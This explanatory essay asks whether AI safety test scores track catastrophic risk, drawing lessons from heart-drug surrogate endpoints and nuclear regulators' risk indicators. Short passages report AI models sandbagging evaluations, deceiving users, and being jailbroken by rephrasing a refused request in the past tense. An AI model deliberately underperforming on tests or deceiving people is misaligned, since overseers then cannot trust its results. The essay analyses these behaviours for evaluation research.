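# Do changes in AI safety test scores track changes in catastrophic risk?

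## Scores, risk and what makes one a proxy for the other

AI developers, government institutes and independent researchers test AI models for signs that they could contribute to serious harm. These structured tests, called evaluations, examine what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or how well its protections hold. Many evaluations are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, which let testers give different models the same questions. Others are looser. In red-teaming, testers act as adversaries and try whatever they think might break the system. In an uplift study, testers give one group of people an AI model and another only ordinary tools, then compare how well the groups do at a task.

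Companies and governments base decisions about releasing models partly on safety test results, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence written with guidance from more than 100 experts. The people making those decisions want to know how likely a disaster is, and they use test scores as a proxy, a quantity measured in place of another that nobody can measure in time. Medicine calls such a proxy a surrogate endpoint and has statistical criteria for deciding when one may replace the outcome itself.

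### Capability, behaviour and safeguard scores

A capability score measures what a system can do. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a cyber test that simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. The score is how far an AI agent (a model acting on a computer by itself) gets through the attack. A higher score suggests more danger because an attacker could do more with the model.

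A behaviour score measures how often a system acts badly when it could do otherwise. For example, testers might give a model a programming task that has no solution and count how often it claims to have solved it. Some reports give the rate of bad behaviour and others the rate of good behaviour, so a model that lies in 4% of cases may be scored as 4% dishonest or 96% honest. A rise in the score is bad news only in the first case.

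Safeguard scores measure how well refusals, filters or monitoring stop harmful use. They are ambiguous in the same way, because a tester who sends a chatbot a thousand dangerous requests can report either the refusal rate, where higher is safer, or the attack-success rate, where higher is more dangerous.

All three can come from testing a model on its own, without a real attacker or victim. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) separates these tests from "contextual" evaluations, such as uplift studies, which look at what people manage to do with the model. A model may recite a laboratory protocol perfectly without giving the user anything a search engine wouldn't have found.

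### Catastrophic risk as a yearly probability

Catastrophic risk is the probability of very large-scale harm in a given year. The threshold for such harm is a convention. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on advanced AI, set it at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than one billion dollars in damage. Older industries have worked with such probabilities for decades. The British nuclear regulator, for example, considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*).

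Nobody can estimate the yearly probability of an AI catastrophe by counting past disasters, because events of this size are very rare or have never happened. A few years without one are also weak evidence that the probability is low. Chatbots have been in mass use for roughly four years, and if the true yearly probability were 10%, the chance of four years without a catastrophe would still be 0.9⁴, or about 66%. That chance would fall below the usual 5% threshold for a surprising result only if the yearly probability were above about 53%.

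*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* makes the same point about a particle collider that some feared might destroy the Earth. The absence of an event puts an upper bound on the risk but doesn't provide an estimate, because the true value may be anywhere below the bound, including zero. Anyone relying on the bound alone has to ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were as high as the bound. For AI, even the bound is unreliable, because the record comes from systems that preceded those of 2026.

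Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that a probability calculated from theory holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If a calculation yields one in a billion but has a one in a thousand chance of containing a mistake, the reader has learned little about the risk.

### Expected harm as a product

Risk analysts get around the missing record by breaking the harm into parts that they can estimate separately. In its simplest form:

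expected harm per year = number of occasions × chance of a harmful attempt on each × chance that the attempt succeeds despite safeguards × damage per success

Published versions of this calculation differ slightly. Anterola and colleagues multiply yearly attack attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, add up the results for every route of attack, and subtract the harm attackers would have caused without AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, split the attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes in a year. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) models safeguards as lost time, because the hours an attacker spends getting around them are not spent on the attack.

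*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the multiplication by estimating what a chatbot operator might owe each year for copyright violations. The estimate assumes a medium-sized platform with 3.6 million queries a year, about 1% of them attempts to get around the model's rules. GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, failed 0.6% of the copyright cases on a benchmark. About 0.2% of infringements end in litigation, at an average cost of about $31,600. Multiplying these figures gives roughly $14,000 a year. Halving the benchmark failure rate would reduce that to $7,000, while moving the same model, with the same score, to a platform with a million daily users would increase it a hundredfold or more.

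The test result supplies only one of the five numbers in that calculation, and other test scores are similarly limited. A behaviour score is evidence about the chance of a harmful attempt when the AI system itself would make the attempt, but not about how many human users mean harm. The chance of success depends on getting past the safeguards and then causing the harm. A safeguard score is evidence about the first step, and a capability score about the second. None of the three scores measures the number of occasions or the damage.

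A more capable model may also attract more attackers or let each of them do more damage, and the general form of the equation in Anterola and colleagues allows for both. Capability can therefore affect every factor in the equation. The test measures its effect on only one of them, so someone has to estimate the rest by other means.

Expected harm is also not quite the same as catastrophic risk. Ten thousand frauds a year at $100,000 each come to a billion dollars of expected harm, as does a 10% yearly chance of a single $10 billion disaster. Only the disaster would be a catastrophe under SB 53, which requires property damage to come from a single incident. To turn the product into a yearly probability of catastrophe, one drops the damage term and counts only successes that cause damage above the chosen threshold. If the expected number of those is small, say 0.01 a year, the probability of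 at least one is almost the same, about 1%.

### What evaluators themselves claim for their scores

The people who design and use these tests mostly acknowledge that scores are an imperfect guide to risk. CSET's explainer says that many of the metrics an evaluator could choose are proxies for the actual risk and "therefore imperfect measures" of it. Koessler and colleagues call a model's capabilities an "imperfect proxy for risk" that leaves out how many malicious actors there are, how able and willing they are to use the model, and how well prepared society is. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes capability as a common proxy that model providers use to measure risk. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) calls capabilities "only indicators of risk,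 not measures of risk".

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the problem that performance on tests before release "does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk". They attribute it to three limitations. Many benchmarks do not measure the ability they claim to, for instance because a model can find the right multiple-choice answer by a shortcut. Good benchmark results do not reliably carry over to real use. Testers cannot foresee every way a system will fail once millions of people have it. In one of their examples, models that researchers had trained to sound warm and empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

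A capability score can overstate or understate risk. Bengio and colleagues observe that tests often seem to overstate how useful a model is in practice, which would make a score too alarming. They also report experiments in which models underperformed during evaluations, known as sandbagging, which would make a score too reassuring. Raising or lowering every score by a fixed amount therefore cannot correct the problem.

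### Direction, size and level

"The score tracks the risk" can mean three things, each requiring stronger evidence than the one before. It can mean that a change in the score shows whether risk rose or fell, that it also shows by how much, or that the score itself shows the yearly probability of a catastrophe.

A score can fail to track even the direction of risk, the least demanding of these. If a developer halves the rate at which its safeguards fail while the number of occasions on which they could fail grows tenfold, the safeguard score improves but expected harm is five times higher. In cybersecurity, defenders can use the same model as attackers to find flaws and fix them first, and Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain which side will gain more. A two-point rise in a score may also be noise if it is reported without an uncertainty estimate or statistical test. *EvalSafetyGap*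 (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used either to compare results.

The size of a change in risk is harder to infer from scores, because that requires a scale on which equal steps in the score mean equal steps in the risk. Yu and colleagues give the example of a toxicity score that falls from 0.48 to 0.23. Nobody has shown that users then meet half as much harm, since the scale's relation to anything outside the benchmark is untested. In multi-step tasks, risk can change much more than the score. If an attack has ten steps that must all work, and the model manages each step 80% of the time, the whole attack succeeds in about 11% of tries. At 90% per step, it succeeds in about 35%, so a gain of one eighth on the individual steps more than triples the attack's success rate. Risk can also change much less than the score, because improving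 at a step that was never the obstacle may raise the score but add little risk.

A claim about the level of risk needs a value for every factor in the product, in real units. Murray, Barrett and colleagues give an illustrative example, in which "we can be 90% confident" that expected annual damage exceeds a billion dollars once a model scores above a certain level on a benchmark. Full risk models attempt this for cyberattacks, though the same researchers concede that there is little data on harm actually caused by AI to check such models against. Low scores are also hard to interpret. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but never an upper one. Someone with more time or a better method may find abilities that the testers missed.

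Yet many safety rules implicitly depend on the level of risk. A company that promises stronger protection once a model passes a capability threshold treats the risk below that threshold as acceptable. Koessler and colleagues found it unclear whether the thresholds companies had set by 2024 kept risk to an acceptable level.

### Two models at one time, or one risk over time

Scores are most informative for comparing two models that go on sale in the same month, to the same public, and face the same criminals and defences. The ratio of their expected harms then depends only on each model's chances of a harmful attempt and of success, because the other factors in the product are the same for both and cancel. These chances are roughly what evaluations try to measure.

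Test scores show which of two models poses more risk only if both models reach people in the same way. Anterola and colleagues account for this by multiplying expected harm by an exposure factor, set at 1 for a model that any programmer can call over the internet. The factor is lower for models with restricted access and can be higher for those with open weights, which anyone may copy and strip of safeguards. Two models with the same capability score can therefore pose quite different risks. Yu and colleagues found a similar gap in mental health. In test scenarios about teenagers' suicide attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 gave inadequate responses at the same rate, 12.5%. The estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times larger for the OpenAI model, mostly because the researchers' rough estimates of platform use gave OpenAI a 59% share and Anthropic 3%.

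When risk is tracked from one year to the next, the other factors that affect it don't cancel out. More people use the systems, attackers learn, defenders patch, and the damage from a successful attack changes as companies hand AI more of their work. A series of test scores records only one of these changes. Such a series also tends not to last. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 showed high or very high saturation, meaning that the best models score too similarly for the test to distinguish them well. Testers then switch to a harder benchmark, and its scores aren't comparable with the old ones.

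### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking the goal it stands for once people optimise it. Optimisation favours any change that raises the measure, including changes that do nothing for the goal.

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about British monetary policy in 1975. How much damage the effect does depends on the gap between measure and goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows this in a very simple model, where the measure equals the goal plus some discrepancy. If the discrepancies follow a bell curve, the law is weak, and the highest scorers are still good, though not as good as they look. If very large discrepancies are common enough (formally, if they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal has), most top scorers have a huge discrepancy. Among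 them the measure and the goal are negatively correlated, so pushing the measure further does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that goal and discrepancy are independent. It finds the same kind of effect for thin tails, and again finds a case of harmful over-optimisation when the discrepancy has a thick tail.

The practical worry with safety scores is that developers train models until they do well on the tests. A model can learn to refuse dangerous requests as the benchmark words them but still answer when a user puts the same request in the past tense. Bengio and colleagues report that this trick has worked. The refusal rate then rises, but an attacker can get an answer with one more attempt. Ulurmak and Kurban warn against attributing every such mismatch to Goodhart's law, though. A badly designed test can also give a good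 score to a model that behaves badly. Blaming optimisation requires evidence that someone was optimising the score and that the link between score and conduct weakened as they did.

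## Heart-rhythm drugs: a proxy tested against deaths

In the 1980s many doctors judged a group of heart drugs by a proxy, the number of irregular heartbeats a patient had in a day. They wanted to prevent sudden death and expected fewer irregular beats to mean fewer deaths. Researchers could check the proxy against deaths because sudden death among heart-attack survivors, unlike an AI catastrophe, is common enough to count. They found that two drugs that suppressed the irregular beats more than doubled the death rate.

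### Why doctors trusted the proxy

Premature ventricular beats are extra contractions that start in the heart's lower chambers. Earlier studies had found that heart-attack survivors who had many of them were more likely to die, regardless of how well their hearts pumped, according to *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989), an editorial by a Cleveland Clinic cardiologist. Doctors could count the beats with a portable recorder called a Holter monitor, and drugs such as encainide and flecainide reduced the count. Finding out whether the drugs also saved lives would take a large trial and many months. Doctors prescribed such drugs "without verified evidence they reduced the risk of sudden death", according to the Japanese *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias*.

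The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved both drugs for life-threatening rhythm disturbances, and for milder ones if they caused symptoms and the doctor thought the benefit worth the risk. Maloney writes that the drugs had also become very popular for suppressing harmless extra beats, and that advertisements in medical journals played down their known tendency to worsen some patients' rhythm. By April 1989 the manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other.

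There was already some reason to doubt the proxy. Trials had shown that beta blockers, an older class of heart drug, helped patients with these arrhythmias live longer after a heart attack, apparently for reasons unrelated to the extra beats. Anyone who ranked drugs by beat suppression would have undervalued beta blockers.

### The trial

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began enrolling patients in 1987. A pilot study of about 500 people had shown that the drugs could suppress premature beats, but it was not designed to measure survival. The trial's sponsor, the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, describes how patients were selected in *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. They needed at least six premature beats an hour on a recording of 18 hours or more, few or no symptoms from those beats, and some loss of the heart's pumping strength.

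Before randomisation, every patient took one or more of the drugs in an open phase, so that doctors could see whether the drugs worked on that person's heartbeat. Only patients whose premature beats fell by at least 80% and short runs of rapid beats by at least 90% entered the main trial. By March 1989, 1,727 of 2,309 recruits had passed this test, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). The investigators then randomly gave each of them an active drug or a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew which.

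This design tested the proxy very directly. A drug had already suppressed the beats in every participant, so a failure to suppress them could not explain a bad result.

In April 1989 the trial's safety board looked at the interim results. Of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide, 56 had died, against 22 of 725 on placebo. The investigators stopped that part of the trial. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991), in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, published the final count, after an average of ten months' follow-up:

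| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The largest excess was in deaths from disturbed rhythm, which doctors had prescribed the drugs to prevent. Echt and colleagues found no difference between the groups in fainting, heart failure, non-fatal heart attacks or the need for a pacemaker, so a doctor who tracked these signs as well as the beat count would still have missed the danger.

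Echt and colleagues could not explain the extra deaths. Maloney had suggested that a drug might turn harmless extra beats into a lethal rhythm, or make the heart more prone to one when its blood supply was low. A later review, *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, attributes the deaths to poor blood supply and scarring from the heart attack.

The investigators continued testing a third drug, moricizine, but stopped that trial early too. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 patients not taking it.

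Cardiologists still argue about how widely the result applies. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* accepts that the result justified a warning for patients like those in the trial, but objects that guidelines then applied it to people with quite different heart conditions, without direct evidence. So even a trial that counts deaths provides direct evidence only about the drugs and the kind of patient it included.

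### Prentice's criteria

In the same month that the safety board saw the deaths, a statistics journal published the best-known definition of a valid proxy. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, requires that a test of whether a treatment affects the proxy also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, list four conditions that statisticians use to check this:

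1. The treatment changes the proxy.
2. The treatment changes the outcome.
3. The proxy carries information about the outcome.
4. Among patients with the same proxy value, the treatment makes no further difference to the outcome.

If T is the true outcome, S the proxy (the surrogate) and Z the treatment, the fourth condition is

f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S)

This condition means that patients with the same proxy value have the same distribution of outcomes, whichever treatment they had. Buyse and colleagues treat it as the central part of the definition. The first two conditions mainly ensure that there is an effect to study, and any sensible proxy will meet the third.

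Correlation between proxy and outcome establishes only the third condition. Premature beats met it, since patients with more of them died more often. If premature beats had also met the fourth condition, patients taking encainide or flecainide, which suppressed these beats, should have died less often than patients on placebo. They died more often, so the drugs must have affected survival in some way that the beat count did not capture.

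The fourth condition is hard to meet even for a proxy much closer to the outcome. Prentice considers breast-cancer screening, where researchers hoped to count diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of waiting for deaths. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that the cancers left out hardly ever kill, but narrow enough that a woman with an advanced cancer has the same chance of dying whether or not she was screened. A broad definition fails if screening finds advanced cancers slightly earlier and earlier treatment helps. A narrower definition fails because it leaves out some dangerous cancers.

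The condition depends on the treatment as well as the proxy and the outcome, so a proxy that meets it for one treatment may not meet it for another. Prentice's example is blood pressure, which might stand in for heart disease in a comparison of two blood-pressure drugs but probably not in a comparison of drugs that lower cholesterol. He was "somewhat pessimistic" about how many proxies would qualify, and cited a large American prevention trial that produced important differences in blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol without the expected difference in deaths from heart disease.

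The fourth condition is also hard to test statistically. Researchers can adjust for the proxy and see whether any effect of treatment remains, but they may fail to find one just because the trial was small. They can instead estimate what share of the treatment's effect passes through the proxy, but this "proportion explained" can exceed 100%. In two trials of ovarian-cancer chemotherapy, Buyse and colleagues calculated it as 134%, with a 95% confidence interval from 73% to 195%.

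### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can improve a proxy that is associated with better survival and still increase deaths. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. An invented example shows how this can happen.

Suppose 1,000 patients take a placebo. Of these, 200 have few irregular beats, and 2% of them die. The other 800 have many, and 8% of them die. That makes 4 + 64 = 68 deaths. Now suppose a drug raises the number of patients with few irregular beats from 200 to 800. Someone relying on the proxy would apply the same death rates and predict 16 + 16 = 32 deaths, less than half as many.

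But the drug is toxic and adds five percentage points to every patient's risk of death. Among the 800 patients with few beats, 7% die, and among the 200 with many, 13% die. That makes 56 + 26 = 82 deaths, 14 more than on placebo. Patients with few beats still do better than patients with many on both the drug and placebo, so no amount of data on that correlation would reveal the problem. Comparing the drug with placebo among patients with few beats does reveal it, because 2% of them die on placebo and 7% on the drug, which violates Prentice's fourth condition.

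*Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates* (VanderWeele, 2013) traces the paradox to three sources. The first is a separate effect of the treatment, such as toxicity. The second is a common cause of the proxy and the outcome. If scarring of the heart causes both the extra beats and the deaths, a drug that removes the beats but leaves the scar does no good, and a small side effect is enough to make it harmful on balance. The third is a mismatch between the people whose proxy improves and the people for whom the proxy matters. A drug might suppress extra beats in 900 patients for whom they are harmless and provoke them in 100 for whom they are deadly. The average count would then fall while deaths rose, even if the drug had no other effect.

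Proxies can also miss benefits. Beta blockers helped patients in ways that didn't depend on reducing irregular heartbeats. Some cancer drugs called checkpoint inhibitors, which help the immune system attack tumours, also seem to have benefits that a proxy misses. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes*, an article in the medical journal JAMA, reports that the drugs' effects on a common proxy, the time a patient lives without the cancer growing, were only modestly correlated with their effects on survival (estimate 0.42, 95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.81). The proxy appears to be insensitive to the drugs' longer-term effects on survival.

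Because of these causal routes, some statisticians doubt that data alone can validate a proxy. Buyse and colleagues cite a 1996 critique by Thomas Fleming and David DeMets as an example. On this view, a good proxy must be causally linked to the outcome, and even then it is unlikely to capture everything a treatment does. Buyse and colleagues accept this but think statistics can still show how much a proxy misses.

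### Effects compared across trials

Their method replaces the question of whether a proxy is valid with the question of how well a new treatment's effect on the proxy predicts its effect on the outcome. This requires a collection of randomised trials that measured both. For each trial, researchers estimate the treatment's effect on the proxy and on the outcome. They then check how closely the two effects correlate across trials.

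The table below shows four invented trials of different heart drugs. Patients with few irregular beats die at half the rate of patients with many, in both the drug and placebo groups of every trial. The last two columns give two possible sets of results.

| Trial | Fall in irregular beats due to the drug | Change in deaths per 1,000 patients, good proxy | Change in deaths per 1,000 patients, useless proxy |
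|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | −5 | +8 |
| B | 40% | −10 | −16 |
| C | 60% | −15 | +20 |
| D | 80% | −20 | −4 |

With the good proxy, each further 20-point fall in beats goes with five fewer deaths, so knowing only that a fifth drug cut beats by 50%, someone could predict about 12 or 13 fewer deaths. With the useless proxy, the correlation across trials is exactly zero. In both cases, though, a doctor looking at individual patients would see that those with fewer beats live longer.

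Buyse and colleagues measure the two relationships separately, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Patient-level R² measures how closely the proxy and the outcome are associated in individual patients, after adjusting for treatment. Trial-level R² measures how much of the variation across trials in the treatment's effect on the outcome is explained by its effect on the proxy. They want both to be high, but a decision about a new treatment depends mainly on the trial-level figure.

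They tried the method on four trials with 1,194 ovarian-cancer patients, which compared a combination of two chemotherapy drugs with the same combination plus a third. The proxy was the time until the disease progressed, and the outcome was survival. Four trials are too few for the method, so they treated each hospital in the two larger trials as a separate trial, which gave them 50 units. The trial-level R² was 0.94 and the patient-level R² was 0.89. As a check, they used the hospitals in the two larger trials to predict the survival effect in the two smaller ones. They predicted that the third drug would lengthen typical survival by about 19% in one trial and 11% in the other (converted from logarithms). The observed figures were about 15% and 3%, well within the wide margins of error.

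They concluded that time to progression could replace survival in such trials. That is about as good as a proxy gets, but all four trials compared the same two treatments, so they couldn't show whether the proxy would work for a different kind of drug. The results for checkpoint inhibitors suggest that it may not. Some of the agreement may also be due to chance. If the healthier patients at a small hospital happened to get the third drug, both their time to progression and their survival would look better. A version of the model that separates such luck from real differences between hospitals gave a similar R², 0.95, but with a standard error of about 0.10 instead of 0.02. The proxy also saved little time, because most patients died within a year of progression.

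In a second example, the proxy was an earlier measurement of the outcome itself. A trial of interferon for an eye disease measured patients' eyesight after six months and again after a year. Buyse and colleagues asked whether the first measurement could stand in for the second. Trial-level R² was 0.69 and patient-level R² was 0.48, and they judged both too low for the six-month measurement to be a reliable proxy.

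### Approval on a proxy

Under its accelerated approval rules, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious disease before this kind of evidence is available, based on a proxy that it considers reasonably likely to predict a benefit. It generally requires the company to run further trials that measure the benefit itself, and it can withdraw the approval if those trials fail.

HIV treatment shows how a field can improve its proxies. Researchers first relied on counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys. Buyse and colleagues say these counts were less misleading than the heartbeats had been, but still did not account for the whole effect of treatment. By 2000, AIDS trials had begun to use the amount of virus in the blood together with the CD4 count in place of clinical outcomes.

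### What AI evaluators would need to do the same

To apply the method to AI, researchers would need many interventions, each with a measured effect on both a test score and harm. These could be new kinds of safety training, filters on a model's answers or releases of new models. In simulations by Buyse and colleagues, their fullest statistical model could usually be fitted with 50 trials, but the calculation failed more than half the time with ten trials that differed little from one another.

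AI evaluators can score a model before and after a change, repeat the test thousands of times, and do the same for dozens of models for far less money than a clinical trial costs. These scores correspond to the column for irregular beats in the invented trials.

Researchers have no outcome data for AI catastrophes comparable to the deaths counted in heart-drug trials. Suppose the yearly probability of an AI catastrophe were 1%, and a safeguard halved it. By the usual formula for planning trials, researchers would need to observe about 65 catastrophes to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At those rates, they would have to watch one world with the safeguard and one without it for more than 4,000 years each. Industries such as nuclear power and oil refining, whose worst accidents are also too rare for trials, have had to look for other kinds of evidence.

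Prentice's fourth condition is still useful for judging a safety score. It requires that two models with the same score be equally dangerous, however they got it. Suppose two models each refuse 98% of a benchmark's dangerous requests, one because it was trained on similar wordings and the other because a filter catches dangerous answers to any wording. The past-tense trick will probably work better on the first model. A refusal score that was a good proxy when developers used filters could therefore become a poor one when they switch to training.

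When a harm is common enough to count, researchers can measure both the test score and the harm itself. OpenAI, for example, compared how often its GPT-5 models deceived users in tests with how often they did so after release. With enough releases, researchers could calculate a trial-level R² for such misbehaviour. Using that figure for catastrophes would mean assuming that the link between score and harm is the same for rare disasters as for everyday failures. Buyse and colleagues call a similar assumption, that a proxy tested on old treatments will work for a new one, a "leap of faith". They add that in medicine it rests mainly on biology, meaning knowledge of how the treatment works.

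## Reactors and refineries: indicators of very rare accidents

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear power plants, has to judge whether a worn part or a relaxed maintenance schedule makes a deadly accident more likely, although it almost never sees one. It uses a chain of proxies that starts with a limit on deaths, translates that into limits on damage to the reactor core, and then links core damage to things a plant can count, such as emergency shutdowns. Few regulators come closer to being able to treat a change in a proxy as a change in risk. But the NRC's indicators did not reveal a serious danger at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. BP relied on a much weaker proxy at its Texas City oil refinery, which exploded in 2005.

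### From deaths to core damage

In 1986 the NRC adopted the goal that a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to the life and health of any member of the public. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) reported that, under this goal, cancer deaths from reactor operations should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of dying of cancer from all other causes. About two in 1,000 Americans die of cancer each year, so the limit is about two in a million per year. In a town of 10,000 people near a plant, that would be one extra death every 50 years, which nobody could detect among about 1,000 other cancer deaths.

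The NRC therefore sets limits on two events inside the plant. Core damage means the nuclear fuel overheats and begins to melt. A large early release means a lot of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can get away. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), better known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, uses core damage frequency as a "surrogate" for the risk of dying of cancer later, and large early release frequency as a surrogate for the risk of dying soon after the accident. The NRC wants core damage to stay below about 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year and large early releases below about 1 in 100,000.

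These proxies are physically linked to the deaths. Most of a plant's radioactive material is in its fuel, and little of that material can escape unless the fuel overheats. But core damage frequency alone would fail Prentice's fourth condition, because two plants with the same frequency pose different risks if one has a weaker containment building around its reactor. The release frequency accounts for much of that difference.

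Some NRC staff came to see core damage as worth preventing for its own sake. They proposed raising its prevention from a supporting objective to a full safety goal, because the existing goals covered only risks to life and health (NRC, 2000).

### Event trees and fault trees

Engineers calculate these frequencies using probabilistic risk assessment. They start with a problem, such as a broken pipe, and draw an event tree that branches according to whether each safety system works. Each path is a possible accident, and some end in core damage. To find the chance that a safety system fails, they draw a fault tree, which traces the failure back to individual parts.

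In an invented example, a pipe leaks once in 100 years. Either of two pumps can replace the lost water. Each fails to start one time in 100, so both fail by coincidence one time in 10,000. But they share a power supply, which fails one time in 1,000.

chance that the pumps fail = (0.01 × 0.01) + 0.001 = 0.0011

core damage frequency = 0.01 leaks a year × 0.0011 = 0.000011, or about 1 in 90,000 a year

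A third pump would reduce this risk by only about 9%, while a second power supply would reduce it by about 90%. Someone who judged the plant by how reliably its pumps started would miss this difference. The fault tree shows how much each measurement matters.

A real assessment has many such paths, but its inputs are often ordinary events. Pumps and valves fail often enough, across many plants, for engineers to estimate their future failure rates. Engineers therefore calculate the core damage frequency partly from observed failures.

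The NRC distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty in the result. Engineers may have the wrong failure rate for a part, or the wrong model of what happens, such as how operators behave under stress. They may also have left something out, which is the hardest error to estimate because nobody has analysed the missing part. The NRC's example of an omission is the influence of how well an organisation is run, which it says analysts cannot yet explicitly assess.

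### Limits on a change in risk

Regulatory Guide 1.174 applies when a plant's operator wants to change something that needs the NRC's approval. The operator calculates how much the change would raise both frequencies and compares the results with these limits:

| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor per year | Increase in large early release frequency, per reactor per year | NRC's usual response |
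|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1 million | Below 1 in 10 million | Considers the change without requiring a calculation of total risk |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | Considers the change only if total core damage frequency is below 1 in 10,000 and total release frequency below 1 in 100,000 |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | Above 1 in 1 million | Does not normally consider the change |

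The evidence the NRC demands depends on what the operator claims. If a change clearly lowers the risk, the operator can usually show this by argument, without a detailed calculation. For a very small increase, the operator has to show the size of the change but usually not the total risk. For a larger increase, the operator has to show both. Few users of AI test scores separate these three claims as carefully.

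To be approved, a change needs more than an acceptable risk estimate. It must also comply with existing regulations, keep several independent layers of protection, preserve safety margins and come with a plan for monitoring its effects. The NRC calls the lines between its risk regions "intentionally blurry" because the models are too approximate to settle close cases. It could in theory have allowed larger increases in risk wherever a plant remained adequately safe, but it chose not to, citing uncertainty and the fact that new safety problems keep emerging even in a mature industry.

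### Colours for plant performance

Since April 2000 the NRC has also used core damage frequency to grade operating plants, under its Reactor Oversight Process. Operators report performance indicators, such as the number of unplanned emergency shutdowns (scrams), and inspectors report findings. The NRC gives each indicator and finding a colour. The table shows the increases in risk that the NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) associates with each colour, and the NRC's thresholds for unplanned scrams per 7,000 hours of reactor operation, about as long as a reactor runs in a year.

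| Colour | Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor per year | Increase in large early release frequency, per reactor per year | Unplanned scrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Normal range | Normal range | Up to 3 |
| White | Up to 1 in 100,000 | Up to 1 in 1 million | More than 3 |
| Yellow | Up to 1 in 10,000 | Up to 1 in 100,000 | More than 6 |
| Red | Above 1 in 10,000 | Above 1 in 100,000 | More than 25 |

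To set the yellow and red thresholds, analysts raised the number of scrams in risk models of a sample of plants and noted where core damage frequency had risen by 1 in 100,000 and by 1 in 10,000. They instead set the boundary between green and white at a value that about 95% of plants would meet, then checked in the models that core damage frequency at that boundary would rise by less than 1 in 100,000. Green therefore mainly means that a plant is normal for the industry, so most plants could share a weakness and all still be rated green.

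Some indicators had no usable link to core damage. In some models, the frequency of core damage hardly changed even when the indicator changed a lot. For other indicators, the NRC relied instead on its regulations or its staff's judgement to set thresholds. For example, it based the thresholds for leaks of reactor cooling water on the leak rate that a plant's licence allowed.

### Green indicators at Davis-Besse

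In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found a hole the size of a pineapple in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked tube and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining still held in the high-pressure water, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If it had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. The NRC's preliminary estimate was that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

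The plant had received only green ratings since the colour ratings began. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an investigation by Congress's auditors, explains how the leak escaped notice. The licence allowed one gallon a minute of leakage from unidentified sources. The plant lost about 0.06 gallons a minute until mid-1998, and the rate then rose to as much as 0.8, mostly because of a faulty valve. After the operator, FirstEnergy, repaired the valve in 1999, the rate settled at 0.15 to 0.25, several times its old level but well under the limit. FirstEnergy later calculated that the tube beside the hole had leaked only about 0.025 gallons a minute, a fortieth of the limit.

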